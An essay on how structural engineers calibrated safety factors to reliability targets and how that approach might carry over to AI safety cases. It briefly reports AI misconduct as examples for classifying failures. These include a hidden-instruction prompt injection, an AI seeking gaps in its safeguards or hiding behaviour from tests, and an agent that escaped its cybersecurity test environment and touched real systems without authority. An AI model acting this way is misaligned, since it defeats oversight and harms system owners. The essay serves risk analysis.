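# Calibrating safety margins for AI systems when failures are not adversarial

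## Safety factors, reliability targets and AI safety cases

A safety factor is the minimum ratio of a system's strength to the load its designers expect it to bear. Load is the demand on the system, such as the weight on a beam or the difficulty or length of a task given to an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Strength, which engineers also call resistance, is the largest load the system can bear without failing. Structural engineers long chose safety factors by judgment, but in the 1970s they began to calculate them from measured variation in loads and materials, aiming for a stated level of reliability. AI developers face a comparable problem when they write safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

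### Allowable stress design

Until the 1960s structural codes relied on allowable stress design. Stress is the force per unit area inside a material, and steel yields, or deforms permanently, when the stress is high enough. Engineers computed the stresses in a structure by assuming it was elastic, meaning that it would spring back once the load came off, and then checked that the stresses stayed below a fixed fraction of the limiting stress. *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, a history by Bruce Ellingwood for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a typical case in which the computed stress must stay below 60% of yield. Steel at that limit could take 1/0.6, or 5/3, times the stress before yielding, and this ratio is the safety factor. Code writers chose such numbers from past experience, and nobody knew what risk of failure they implied. Real structures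 also seldom behave elastically all the way to failure.

The fractions varied with the material. According to the National Bureau of Standards' *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion* (NBS Special Publication 577, 1980), designers could stress compact steel sections in bending to 0.66 of yield, concrete under the 1951 code to between 0.225 and 0.45 of its strength, and timber to between 0.2 and 0.25 of the short-term strength of small, clear specimens. These fractions correspond to safety factors of about 1.5 for the steel, 2.2 to 4.4 for the concrete and 4 to 5 for the timber. The differences reflected the profession's sense of how variable each material was. Galambos pointed out in *Load Factor Design of Steel Buildings* (1972) that a factor of this kind seems to promise absolute safety but is only a professional judgment about what will be safe most of the time.

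The same safety factor could also leave two structures with quite different risks. If an engineer designs two concrete roofs, one a heavy beam and slab and the other a lighter folded plate, for the same snow and the same allowable stresses, the heavy roof is less likely to fail. Engineers can estimate a roof's weight much more precisely than the weight of future snow, and the roof's own weight makes up more of the total load on the heavy roof.

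The problem was worse where one load offset another. In an example from the National Bureau of Standards, a structure's own weight compresses its base with a stress of 400 pounds per square inch (psi), while the design wind pulls one edge of the base upward with 500 psi, leaving a net tension of 100 psi. If the material can withstand 200 psi in tension, the safety factor appears to be 2. But a wind load only 20% higher pulls with 600 psi, which doubles the net tension to 200 psi, the material's limit. Investigators attributed the failure of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England to this problem.

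### Why judgment gave way

Safety factors chosen by judgment still had a good record. Galambos noted in 1972 that the American steel specification had been in use since 1921 without serious and consistent complaint, and he inferred that the probability of failure it implied was at least acceptable. Dennis Mertz similarly observed in ASPIRE's *AASHTO LRFD* (2008) that code writers had picked the factors for highway bridges subjectively, and that experience had shown the bridges to be safe but not how safe.

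NIST explains this success by arguing that judgment works while a technology is stable or changes slowly, because engineers have time to learn from failures and revise the code. Over roughly a century of formal calculation, they mostly lowered their safety factors. Judgment stops working when construction practice changes faster than engineers can gain experience with it, or when the public no longer accepts collapses as a way of learning.

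A series of disasters exposed deficiencies in the safety provisions of existing codes. Hurricane Camille struck the US Gulf Coast in 1969, earthquakes hit San Fernando in 1971 and Managua in 1972, and Cyclone Tracy hit Darwin in 1974. In January 1978, the roof of the Hartford Civic Arena in Connecticut collapsed after snow and freezing rain. Staff of the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, helped investigate these and other events that revealed such deficiencies.

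Separate committees wrote the rules for steel, concrete, timber and other materials, and some researchers had begun to propose new probability-based rules for one material at a time. If each committee had then set its own load requirements, those requirements could easily have been incompatible. A single building may have concrete slabs, a steel frame and aluminium curtain walls, and its designer needs one set of snow and wind loads for all of them.

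### From safety factors to failure probabilities

The theory that replaced judgment drew heavily on aircraft design in the Second World War, which had convinced engineers that they could treat loads and material properties as random. Professional committees in Britain and the United States took up the idea after the war. For the American committee, Freudenthal (1956) set out procedures for deriving safety factors from the expected variation in loads and strengths, along with economic considerations.

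Freudenthal went further in *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* (1962). Two beams made to the same drawing differ in strength, and two winters differ in snowfall, so the ratio of strength to load has a statistical distribution. A single figure such as 5/3 can describe only the middle of that distribution, not how often the ratio drops below 1 and the structure fails. He therefore wanted to replace the conventional factor with the probability of failure, which is the chance that load exceeds strength during a stated period, such as the fifty years for which a building should stand. The period matters because a longer life gives more opportunities for an extreme load.

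To calculate such a probability, engineers must first define failure. They call the condition beyond which a structure has failed a limit state. Galambos, in *Load and Resistance Factor Design* (1981), preferred this term because people associate "failure" with collapse, and many limit states involve no collapse. For a water tank, the limit state that governs the design may be a leak. Engineers distinguish ultimate limit states, such as buckling or overturning, from serviceability limit states, such as a floor that vibrates enough to annoy the people on it. They can tolerate a higher probability of the vibration than of the buckling.

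Turning the theory into a usable code took about two decades. Engineers rarely knew the full distribution of any load or strength, so *A Probability-Based Structural Code* (Cornell, 1969) proposed a framework that needed only averages and a measure of spread. The framework covered measurable variation and what Cornell called "professional" uncertainties, such as workmanship and simplified analysis. In 1974 Canada introduced what Galambos described as the first steel design specification to use this approach. Canadian engineers used the old and new standards side by side for ten years, and *Limit States Design of Steel Structures in Canada* (1984) reported more uniform safety and weight savings that could reach 10% or more.

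In the United States, Ellingwood set out to write load requirements that would suit every common building material. Galambos, Cornell and James MacGregor joined him at the National Bureau of Standards in the summer of 1979, and the Bureau published their work as Special Publication 577 in June 1980. They estimated the reliability of existing designs using the reliability index, then replaced the single safety factor with several, computed to give new designs similar but more consistent reliability. A designer now multiplies the permanent weight of a building by 1.2 and the load from its occupants by 1.6, since occupants are harder to predict, and checks the total against a reduced figure for strength, without having to work with probabilities.

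The American concrete code already had separate factors for strength, permanent weight and occupancy, chosen largely by judgment. Deriving such factors from statistics was new.

The national load standard, A58, adopted the new factors in its 1982 edition, and according to NIST they remained essentially unchanged through the 1998 edition. Bridge engineers made the same change, first in Ontario in the late 1970s and then across the United States in specifications published in 1994. *Comparison of Stability Design Criteria Around the World* (Galambos, 2002) describes a general shift to limit states codes during the 1980s and 1990s, including the Eurocodes.

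Code writers took their reliability targets largely from past practice, which rested on factors that earlier engineers had picked subjectively. Mertz concluded that new bridges had become more uniformly safe, but that the level of safety remained "relatively subjective". Engineers did gain a way to make that level explicit and to hold different designs to it.

### Safety cases and their use in AI

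*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces safety cases to sectors such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where assurance had meant following product design rules. After accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s, critics argued that these rules did not push companies to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. Safety cases, developed partly in response, make the developer responsible for doing so. A safety case contains an objective, an argument that the system meets it, evidence for the argument and the conditions under which the conclusion holds. A reviewer examines it before someone decides whether to build, license or release the system.

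The committee behind a building code decides what level of safety is adequate and computes the safety factors, which thousands of designers then follow without having to defend them. AI developers have no equivalent committee. Buhl and colleagues hold that a developer must show both that it has met its own thresholds and why meeting them keeps the risk acceptable. Their illustrative safety case has the objective of keeping the chance that the system causes an event killing 1,000 people or more below one in ten million per year. Its evidence includes capability evaluations, expert consultation and reports from outside testers who try to break the system, which are unlike the tables of measured steel strengths behind a structural code.

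Several leading AI developers now use safety cases or something close to them. Google DeepMind (February 2025) announced that it would write one when a model reached a capability level that could bring severe risk, and would make the model generally available only if a corporate governance body approved the case. By September, it was extending its reviews to large internal deployments of models able to advance AI research itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is structured much like a safety case. Its section on misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend) bases its argument on eight main claims, several of which express likelihood in words such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely".

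OpenAI has gone less far. In September 2026, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. The company treats full safety cases as an aspiration and doubts that they can easily match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

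*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda in 2024, and that its researchers then produced templates for particular arguments, such as the argument that a model cannot mount serious cyberattacks.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases are effective in any industry. They note that practitioners mostly think well of the method, but that critics accuse it of creating false assurance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) leaves open whether safety cases suit a technology that changes as fast as frontier AI. Fast change also undermined the old structural safety factors, but the engineers who replaced those factors could work out a target from decades of satisfactory buildings. AI developers have no record of that length.

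### Failures with and without an adversary

Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a system that carries out computer tasks with little supervision, to clear old files from a shared drive. The agent confuses two similar folder names and deletes the wrong file. This failure is non-adversarial because no one caused it by searching for a weakness in the system and exploiting it. It would be adversarial if someone who wanted the file gone had hidden an instruction in a document the agent would read, trying different wordings until the agent obeyed. An AI system can also be the adversary, if it looks for gaps in its safeguards or hides its behaviour from tests. Real incidents can be harder to classify than these two examples.

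The distinction between adversarial and non-adversarial failures matters because structural reliability theory assumes that loads and strengths, however uncertain, show statistical regularity. The snow load on a roof, for example, does not depend on whether the roof is weak. An agent's mix-ups over folder names may show a similar regularity, in which case a developer could count them over many tasks and estimate how often they will recur. Counting past attacks is a much poorer way to predict what a determined attacker will try next. Yet much of the content of the safety cases that AI developers have begun to write concerns people who would misuse a model and models that might act against their developers. The question is whether an AI safety case can set margins the way a building code does, and for which failures.

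## How structural engineers calibrate safety factors to a target reliability

Calibration means choosing safety factors so that designs that follow them come close to a target reliability. *Calibration to Determine Load and Resistance Factors for Geotechnical and Structural Design* (Allen, Nowak and Bathurst, 2005) sets out the steps for American bridge engineers. A code committee writes down the limit state and collects statistics on everything that affects it. It then computes the reliability of existing designs, chooses a target in light of the results, and solves for the factors that reach that target. The engineers who wrote the American building factors around 1980 also checked how much reliability still varied between designs.

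### Load and strength statistics

Engineers need the mean and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) for each load and each kind of strength. They usually express the mean as a ratio to the specified value, the figure printed in a code or handbook, so that the same statistics can apply to structures of any size.

In his 1981 paper, Galambos multiplied three such ratios to estimate the strength of a continuous steel beam. The first is the strength of beams in laboratory tests divided by the strength that theory predicted, with a mean of 1.06 over 41 tests. The second is the actual yield stress of steel divided by the specified yield stress, with a mean of 1.05. The third is the actual cross-section of a beam divided by the handbook figure, with a mean of 1.00. Their coefficients of variation are 0.07, 0.10 and 0.05, respectively. Independent variations of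 this size combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 0.13 for the beam as a whole.

Loads vary more than steel does. The National Bureau of Standards compiled figures for the largest load a building would bear in fifty years. The coefficient of variation is 0.10 for dead load (the permanent weight of the structure), 0.25 for live load (the weight of occupants and their belongings), 0.26 for snow, 0.37 for wind, and more than 1.00 for earthquakes.

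Measured scatter understates the total uncertainty because researchers collect much of their data under controlled conditions and analyse it with simplified models. The Bureau therefore added a second coefficient of variation for errors in the models themselves. It distinguished these errors from natural scatter by asking whether more information would reduce the uncertainty. A better theory of columns would improve predictions of column strength, while snowfall stays just as variable however much of it is sampled.

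Where data were scarce, the Bureau allowed engineers to estimate a variable's mean and standard deviation from a range. Suppose experienced engineers believe that about 95% of values fall between 80 and 120, with values in the middle more likely than those at the ends. The mean is then the midpoint, 100. The range covers about four standard deviations, so the standard deviation is about 10 and the coefficient of variation is about 0.10.

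### The reliability index

A member fails when its strength, R, is less than the load effect, Q, which is the bending moment or other force that the loads produce in it. The reliability index, β, measures how far the average case lies from failure:

β = ln(R̄ / Q̄) / √(V_R² + V_Q²)

Here R̄ is the mean strength, Q̄ is the mean load effect, V_R and V_Q are their coefficients of variation, and ln is the natural logarithm.

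The formula follows from treating the ratio R/Q as the uncertain quantity. The member fails when R/Q drops below 1, or equivalently when ln(R/Q) drops below 0. When the coefficients of variation V_R and V_Q are both below about 0.30, the mean of ln(R/Q) is close to ln(R̄/Q̄) and its standard deviation is close to √(V_R² + V_Q²). Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives the number of standard deviations between the average case and failure.

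If ln(R/Q) follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, β also fixes the probability of failure:

P = Φ(−β)

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so Φ(−β) is the share of a bell curve more than β standard deviations below its mean. A β of 2.5 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 160, a β of 3.0 to about 1 in 740, and a β of 3.5 to about 1 in 4,300. Engineers use these nominal failure probabilities to compare designs and do not expect them to match the rate at which real buildings fail.

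Code writers generally preferred to work with β itself. The National Bureau of Standards' *Reliability Basis of Load and Resistance Factors for Reinforced Concrete Design* (1978) explains that engineers often know only the mean and variance of a load or strength reliably. Those two figures describe the middle of a distribution well enough, but failures happen in the tails, where the computed probability depends heavily on the distribution the engineer assumes. An engineer can still use β to rank two designs without knowing the tails, provided both calculations handle uncertainty the same way.

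### A worked example: the two-span beam

Galambos illustrated the calculation with a steel floor beam that runs continuously over a central support. Each of its two spans is 28 feet long, and the beams are 32 feet apart, so each span carries 896 square feet of floor. The dead load is 57.5 pounds per square foot. The draft load standard reduced the basic live load from 50 pounds per square foot to 30, because people and furniture are unlikely to load such a large area fully at once.

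In this example, the beam reaches its limit state when the steel has yielded at enough points for the beam to fold as if hinged there. The theoretical bending strength needed to prevent this is wL²/11.66, where w is the load per foot of beam and L is the span.

The mean dead load is 1.05 times the specified load, or 1,932 pounds per foot of beam, and produces a bending moment of 1,559 kip-inches (a kip is 1,000 pounds of force). The mean live load of 960 pounds per foot adds about 775 kip-inches, for a mean load effect of 2,333 after rounding. The standard deviations are 10% of the dead-load moment and 25% of the live-load moment, or about 156 and 194 kip-inches. The combined standard deviation is about 249, so V_Q is 0.11. Live load produces a third of the mean moment but about 60% of the variance.

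Galambos then designed the beam in three ways. The elastic rules in Part 1 of the 1978 American steel specification led to a beam 21 inches deep that weighs 62 pounds per foot. Its plastic section modulus, which measures how much bending a cross-section can resist once all of it has yielded, is 144 cubic inches. The specified yield stress is 36 kips per square inch. Galambos multiplied these two figures by 1.17, to allow for the difference between mean and specified strength, and got a mean strength of 6,065 kip-inches. The reliability index is therefore:

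β = ln(6,065 / 2,333) / √(0.13² + 0.11²) = 0.955 / 0.170 = 5.6

Part 2 of the same specification permitted plastic design, which uses the strength that remains after the steel first yields. Its rules multiplied both loads by 1.7 and required a modulus of 101 cubic inches. The proposed new method multiplied dead load by 1.2, live load by 1.6 and strength by 0.85, and required a modulus of 99 cubic inches. Both calculations led to the same standard beam, which is 18 inches deep and weighs 50 pounds per foot.

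| Design rules | Weight of beam (pounds per foot) | Plastic section modulus (cubic inches) | Mean strength (kip-inches) | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic design, 1978 | 62 | 144 | 6,065 | 5.6 |
| Plastic design, 1978 | 50 | 101 | 4,254 | 3.5 |
| Proposed new method | 50 | 101 | 4,254 | 3.5 |

Under the same specification, an engineer who followed the elastic rules for a beam would have used 24% more steel than one who followed the plastic rules. The nominal failure probability would have been about 1 in 90 million for the heavier beam and about 1 in 4,300 for the lighter one.

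Galambos's three strength ratios multiply to 1.11, not the published 1.17, and 1.11 is also the value he lists for continuous beams elsewhere in the paper. Using 1.11 lowers β to about 5.3 for the elastic design and about 3.2 for the other two. The comparison between the methods still holds, and the new method's β is closer to its target of 3.0.

### Choosing a target from existing designs

A national code needs a target based on more than one beam, so the National Bureau of Standards team repeated the calculation, using a more advanced method, for steel, reinforced and prestressed concrete, aluminium, masonry and glued timber. For each type of member, they took a design just strong enough to satisfy the code then in force and computed its β for a range of load mixes.

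| Member and loading | Typical β under the codes of the 1970s |
|---|---|
| Brick wall in compression, inspected workmanship | 7.4 |
| Brick wall in compression, uninspected workmanship | 4.7 |
| Concrete beam, dead load and snow | 3.1 |
| Steel beam, dead load and snow | 2.9 |
| Concrete beam, dead and live load | 2.8 |
| Steel beam, dead and live load | 2.5 |
| Glued timber beam, dead and live load | 2.2 to 2.6 |
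| Concrete beam in shear, minimum reinforcement | 2.0 |
| Steel beam, earthquake in Boston | 2.0 |
| Steel beam, earthquake in Los Angeles | 1.5 |

The figures for brick are high because masonry codes were very cautious. Tests showed that the average inspected wall was about five times as strong as specified, whereas the average steel beam was only about 7% stronger than specified. Nobody had quantified the reserve in masonry codes in these terms.

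Values between 2.5 and 3.0 were common among beams and columns, and engineers broadly agreed that such designs were satisfactory. The team therefore set targets of 3.0 for gravity loads (dead load with live load or snow), 2.5 for combinations with wind, and 1.75 for combinations with earthquakes. Under the bell-curve conversion, these targets correspond to nominal failure probabilities of about 1 in 740, 1 in 160 and 1 in 25 over fifty years.

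The targets accept a higher probability of failure in an earthquake than under the weight of a building's occupants. The reliability index for wind was also lower, partly because an old rule let designers raise allowable stresses by a third when wind was acting. The team suspected that real buildings were safer in wind than calculated, because the analysis ignored the load shared by cladding and neighbouring members. Since the lower values did not seem to be causing problems in buildings, the team kept them as targets. It also said that the profession could either justify the difference or agree to raise the wind and earthquake loads, but that a report on load factors was the wrong place to settle the matter.

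Engineers can choose a target in other ways, such as by weighing the cost of failure, but the survey gave a figure that designers already accepted in practice. Using that figure ensured that thousands of sound buildings would not suddenly fall short of the new code and that new buildings would not need much more material. According to NIST, a design with a failure probability above the target is unacceptable, and one with a probability far below it is needlessly expensive.

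### What the target implies for a single safety factor

Once engineers have a target, they can turn the formula around and find the margin it requires:

R̄ / Q̄ = exp(β √(V_R² + V_Q²))

For Galambos's beam, with V_R of 0.13 and V_Q of 0.11, a β of 3.0 requires a mean strength 1.67 times the mean load effect. With the corrected strength ratio of 1.11, the beam needs a plastic section modulus of about 97 cubic inches. The new design rules, which use simple multiplications, required 99 cubic inches, very close to the result of the full calculation.

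A less predictable load, with V_Q of 0.25 and everything else unchanged, raises the required ratio to 2.33. If the designer kept the old ratio of 1.67, β would fall to 1.8 and the nominal failure probability would rise from 1 in 740 to about 1 in 29.

A single safety factor cannot suit both steady and variable loads. If a committee sets it at 1.67, structures with variable loads are much less safe than the committee intended, but at 2.33, structures with steady loads use far more material than they need. The heavy and light concrete roofs that engineers designed for the same snow had this problem. With calibration, the committee can calculate how much to increase the margin as uncertainty grows.

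The formula also shows where better information would lower the required ratio most. In the case with V_Q of 0.25, eliminating all variation in strength would lower the ratio only from 2.33 to 2.12, because load variation is the larger term under the square root. Halving the load variation to 0.125 would lower it to 1.72.

### Load and resistance factor design

A code could give designers the exponential formula and tell them to look up coefficients of variation. American committees instead adopted load and resistance factor design (LRFD), which hides the statistics inside a few fixed multipliers. The designer checks that:

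φR_n ≥ γ_D D_n + γ_L L_n

R_n is the specified strength, and D_n and L_n are the effects of the specified dead and live loads. The resistance factor φ is normally below 1 and allows for weak members. The load factors γ_D and γ_L are normally above 1 and allow for heavy loads. Other loads, such as wind, enter as further terms on the right.

Using separate factors for strength and for each type of load makes the overall margin depend on the mix of loads. Suppose a steel beam has a resistance factor of 0.85 and load factors of 1.2 for dead load and 1.6 for live load. If the live load is half the dead load, the beam's specified strength must be at least 1.57 times the total specified load. If the live load is three times the dead load, it must be at least 1.76 times the total.

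Fixed factors cannot hit the target exactly for every mix of loads, so the National Bureau of Standards team looked for the set that came closest overall. For each mix, they computed the strength that would give exactly the target β and the strength that a trial set of factors would require. They squared the difference between the two and weighted it by how common the mix was. The best factors minimised the sum of these weighted squares. Squaring penalises a design that is too weak and one that is too strong by the same amount equally. The team knew of more elaborate schemes that penalised weak designs more heavily or counted costs over a building's life, but preferred a simple one for a first attempt.

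They estimated the weights themselves, with little survey data to support them. For steel beams, they gave the largest weight, 35%, to cases where the live load was twice the dead load. For concrete beams, which are heavier, they gave 45% to cases where the live load was half the dead load. They found that the results depended more on the range of load mixes than on the weights within it.

The final factors also reflected what designers would accept. The calculated optimum for the dead-load factor was about 1.10, but the team doubted that the profession would agree to such a low figure and fixed it at 1.2. With the dead-load factor at 1.2, the best live-load factor was 2.10 for steel beams, 1.83 for concrete beams with high-strength reinforcement and 1.38 for glued timber beams. The team needed a single live-load factor for all materials and wanted to use the same one for snow. Both 1.6 and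 1.7 would have worked, and the team picked 1.6 because it gave each material's committee slightly more freedom in choosing resistance factors.

Those committees could then account for differences between materials through the resistance factors. With load factors of 1.2 and 1.6, the best-fitting resistance factors were 0.78 for steel beams and 0.81 for concrete beams, both at a target reliability index (β) of 3.0, and 0.66 for timber beams at a target of 2.5. A committee could also choose a different β and adjust the resistance factor to match. For a typical steel beam with equal dead and basic live loads, a resistance factor of 0.82 gave a β of 3.0, 0.85 gave 2.8 and 0.90 gave 2.5.

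Combined loads needed another rule. The heaviest crowd in fifty years is unlikely to arrive during the worst storm in fifty years, so adding the two maximum loads would be wasteful. The team assumed that the worst total occurs when one load reaches its lifetime maximum and the others are at whatever level they have at that moment. Designers check each case in turn. When wind is the main load, for example, they use 1.2 times the dead load, 1.3 times the wind load and only 0.5 times the live load.

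Engineers also check for loads that oppose each other, using 0.9 times the dead load against 1.3 times the wind load. This check addresses the weakness that investigators blamed for the Ferrybridge collapse. In the Bureau's example, the old method gave an apparent safety factor of 2. The new check lowers the compression from the structure's weight from 400 psi to 360 psi and raises the tension from the wind from 500 psi to 650 psi, leaving a net tension of 290 psi. The material can withstand only 200 psi, so the design fails the check.

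### Checking the spread across designs

The new factors were meant to make reliability more uniform, and the team tested whether they did. Under the 1978 elastic rules, representative reliability values for steel beams ranged from 2.1, where wind dominated, to 3.1 for a large floor area under live load. Under the new factors, with φ at 0.85, a similar set of cases ranged from 2.5 to 3.0. Concrete beams were close to 3, and concrete columns, which had a lower resistance factor, were at about 3.25.

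Galambos ran the same check over a continuous range of floor areas and load ratios for a simply supported steel beam. The new method held β near 3.0 throughout. He reported that the new criteria were based on studies of thousands of structural elements.

The amount of material changed little. With the same resistance factor of 0.85, a typical steel roof beam under snow needed a cross-section about 4% stronger than before, while a typical floor beam's could be about 4% weaker. The National Bureau of Standards team had intended the new code to produce much the same buildings overall.

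### The Hasofer-Lind index and the design point

Early versions of the reliability index, β, could give different values for the same structure depending on how an engineer wrote down the limit state. One common version divides the mean difference between strength and load by the standard deviation of that difference. The Bureau applied it to a steel beam carrying a fixed bending moment. β was 3.97 when it defined failure as bending strength falling below the moment, and 4.28 when it defined failure as yield stress falling below the stress in the steel. Both definitions describe the same physical event, yet the nominal failure probabilities differ by a factor of nearly four.

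Michael Hasofer and Niels Lind removed this ambiguity in 1974. Their method rescales every uncertain quantity so that its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. An engineer can plot two such quantities, such as yield stress and section size, as the axes of a graph. The average beam is at the origin, and the limit state is a line or curve separating the values at which a beam survives from those at which it fails. The Hasofer-Lind index is the shortest distance from the origin to that curve. Rewriting the equation does not move the curve, so the index stays the same.

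The nearest point on the curve, called the design point, represents approximately the most likely way for the member to fail. The first-order reliability method, or FORM, replaces the curve with a straight line through the design point and computes the failure probability from that line. With more than two quantities, the line becomes a flat surface, but the procedure is the same.

FORM can also handle distributions that are not normal. The engineer replaces each one with a normal curve that has the same height and the same cumulative probability at the design point. This changes the distance and therefore moves the design point, so a computer repeats the calculation until β settles, usually within about five rounds. For the Bureau's steel beam, β went from an initial guess of 3.0 to 5.00, then settled at 5.14.

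The design point for that beam has a yield stress 36% below its mean and a section modulus 13% below. If the beam fails, weak steel will probably have contributed more than an undersized section. Code writers can also calculate safety factors from the design point. A load factor is the load at that point divided by its specified value, and a resistance factor is the corresponding ratio for strength. A highly variable load lies further above its mean at the design point, so it gets a larger load factor.

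The first-order reliability method (FORM) made the most difference where loads opposed each other, a case the earlier formulas handled badly. Elsewhere, a simpler method that ignores the shapes of the distributions gave similar results.

### Recalibrating with new data

Because a calibrated factor is based on recorded statistics, engineers can revise it when those statistics improve. The 2014 edition of the American highway bridge code still used load and strength data from the 1970s and early 1980s. Nowak and Iatsko (2017), in *Revised load and resistance factors for the AASHTO LRFD Bridge Design Specifications*, repeated the calibration with better traffic data.

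The original live-load statistics came from a Canadian survey of fewer than 10,000 trucks. By 2017 American agencies had automatic weighing records for 34 million vehicles at 37 sites in 18 states. Nowak and Iatsko ran the recorded vehicles across model spans of 30 to 200 feet, calculated the bending and shear each one caused, and extrapolated to the largest effect expected in 75 years.

β varied little among bridges designed to the existing code and was about 3.5, the level the code's writers had intended. The better data therefore supported the overall margin, but they also showed that the code's standard truck loading was too light for short spans.

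Nowak and Iatsko also criticized how the code divided its margin between load and strength. The original calibration had set each load factor so that the factored load was two standard deviations above the mean, then adjusted the resistance factors to reach the target reliability. At the design point, the loads are less extreme than that and the strengths are lower, so the calculated load and resistance factors were both about 10% smaller.

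| Steel bridge girder | 2014 code | Calculated | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead load factor | 1.25 (1.50 for road surface) | 1.03 to 1.17 | 1.20 |
| Live load factor | 1.75 | mostly 1.40 to 1.50 | 1.60 |
| Resistance factor | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The recommended load factors are lower, but designers must also count on less strength, so the bridges would not be weaker. Dividing the recommended live-load factor by the resistance factor gives 1.78, compared with 1.75 in the existing code. Nowak and Iatsko estimated that their factors would require 3% to 5% more bending strength overall.

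The update was only partial. It kept the old strength figures because nobody had yet worked newer material data into a model of complete girders. Tests since the original calibration had shown that concrete and reinforcing steel had become more consistent, and by the update's own estimate, the average girder was 5% to 10% stronger than the old statistics implied.

### The place of judgment

The bridge table shows people rounding calculated results to numbers they prefer, as the building-code team did with dead load. Galambos was open about this. His flowchart of the process places judgment and past experience alongside the probabilistic model, and he wrote that both play a crucial role. He thought probability theory gives committees tools for making "rational rather than intuitive judgments".

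Both the data and the target depend on judgment. Galambos described his strength statistics for steel beams as the best that "a number of experienced people could come up with" from the available information. Steel committees traditionally made connections stronger than the members they join, because a connection costs little and its failure can be disastrous. The new method kept this custom by giving connections a β of 4.0 or more. The National Bureau of Standards acknowledged that an earlier proposal for steel had set the difference in β between connections and members arbitrarily. For concrete, the Bureau's illustrative calculations used a β of 3.0 for members that bend visibly before they break and 3.5 for most of those that can fail without warning.

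Committees must also decide how much a structure depends on any single member. If a pile in a large group fails, its neighbours can take up its load, but a lone shaft under a bridge pier has no such backup. Allen and colleagues report that researchers have accepted a β of about 2.3 for each pile in a group of five or more, but recommend 3.5 where one foundation element carries the whole pier. Similarly, a bridge whose girders each have a β of 3.5 can have a β above 5.5 as a system.

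When the data are poor, Allen and colleagues advise committees to give more weight to the level of safety in past successful practice. Committees can then use the reliability calculation to judge whether that practice was cautious or lax, without letting it alone determine the factor. This approach requires a record of successful practice.

Galambos called the computed reliability "notional" because it includes only the natural variation in loads, materials and dimensions. V_R and V_Q do not include human errors, such as a designer misreading a drawing or a contractor leaving out a bolt, which Galambos left to other control measures.

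## Deciding which AI failures count as non-adversarial

A structural engineer defines the limit state, the point beyond which a structure counts as having failed, before collecting statistics. A developer calibrating a safety margin for an AI system also has to define failure first. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, documented evidence and an operating envelope, which is the set of users, tasks, tools and conditions that the claim covers.

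For the agent that clears old files from a company's shared drive, the envelope might be the company's own employees, one storage service and requests written in English. The evidence would be test results and records of use for that exact setup. If the developer changes the model, its instructions or its tools, Pan and colleagues want the affected parts tested again, because the earlier results may no longer apply. Evidence about an AI system can therefore go out of date much sooner than strength data for bridges, which stayed in use for decades.

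### Defining failure for the whole system

Pan and colleagues count wrong answers as failures, but also unacceptable conduct along the way, such as an unauthorised action or a breach of privacy, even if the final result is right. They count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and passes the question to a person.

The definition also has to cover more than the AI model. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety engineering, objects that people confuse reliability with safety, and *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) applies her objection to AI. Reliability was a good guide to safety when most accidents began with a broken component, but many accidents now happen while every component works as designed, so high reliability is not sufficient for safety. It is also not necessary. For example, aircraft can fly safely with AI weather forecasts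 that are sometimes wrong, because crews get real-time measurements and train for sudden changes.

Pan and colleagues give an example that fits the objection. An AI maintenance assistant retrieves a repair procedure that a newer one has replaced. The language model presents it as current, the technician accepts it, and the repair goes wrong, even though no single component appears to have failed.

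A developer can answer Leveson by defining failure for the whole system, including the people in it. For the maintenance assistant, a failure would be a technician carrying out an outdated procedure, whatever the cause. The developer can count such events, and a low count is much stronger evidence of safety than a low error rate for the language model alone.

Under this definition, measuring each component's failure rate and multiplying the results isn't enough, because the components may not fail independently. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss one error in 100. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss the same error once in 10,000 cases. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so if the reviewers share a model, the true rate could be much closer to one in 100.

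Defining failure more broadly answers only part of the objection. Dobbe points out that people with malicious intent can use an accurate facial recognition system to marginalise a group, a harm that counting malfunctions would miss. He also argues that claims about a model's safety are meaningless without a context of use, and calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron. A developer can make the whole-system reply for the file-clearing agent, but not for the general-purpose model inside it.

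### Four levels of failure

To help engineers find what went wrong, Pan and colleagues sort AI failures into four levels.

| Level | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical component | The model, its data or its supporting software produces a bad result | Air Canada's chatbot gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares |
| 2. Operational loop | The agent's cycle of sensing, thinking and acting breaks down, even if each output looks plausible | An agent relies on an out-of-date memory or retries a step without limit |
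| 3. Agentic conduct | The agent's actions violate rules on matters such as authorisation, honesty or privacy | An agent in a cybersecurity test affects real systems that it had no authority to touch |
| 4. Network and governance | Connections between agents, or the oversight of them, let errors through | Several agents built on one model make the same mistake, so none of them catches it |

One incident can involve all four levels. In the cybersecurity tests that Pan and colleagues discuss, an agent found a way out of its test environment (level 1), kept going past the intended boundary (level 2), affected real systems (level 3) and exposed weak oversight of the test (level 4).

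The levels show where a failure arose, but not whether anyone intended it. Level 2, for example, covers both stale memories and memories that an attacker planted. A developer might be able to use records of past use to estimate how often memories go stale, but planted memories need different treatment. The developer therefore also has to sort failures by intent.

### Three screening questions

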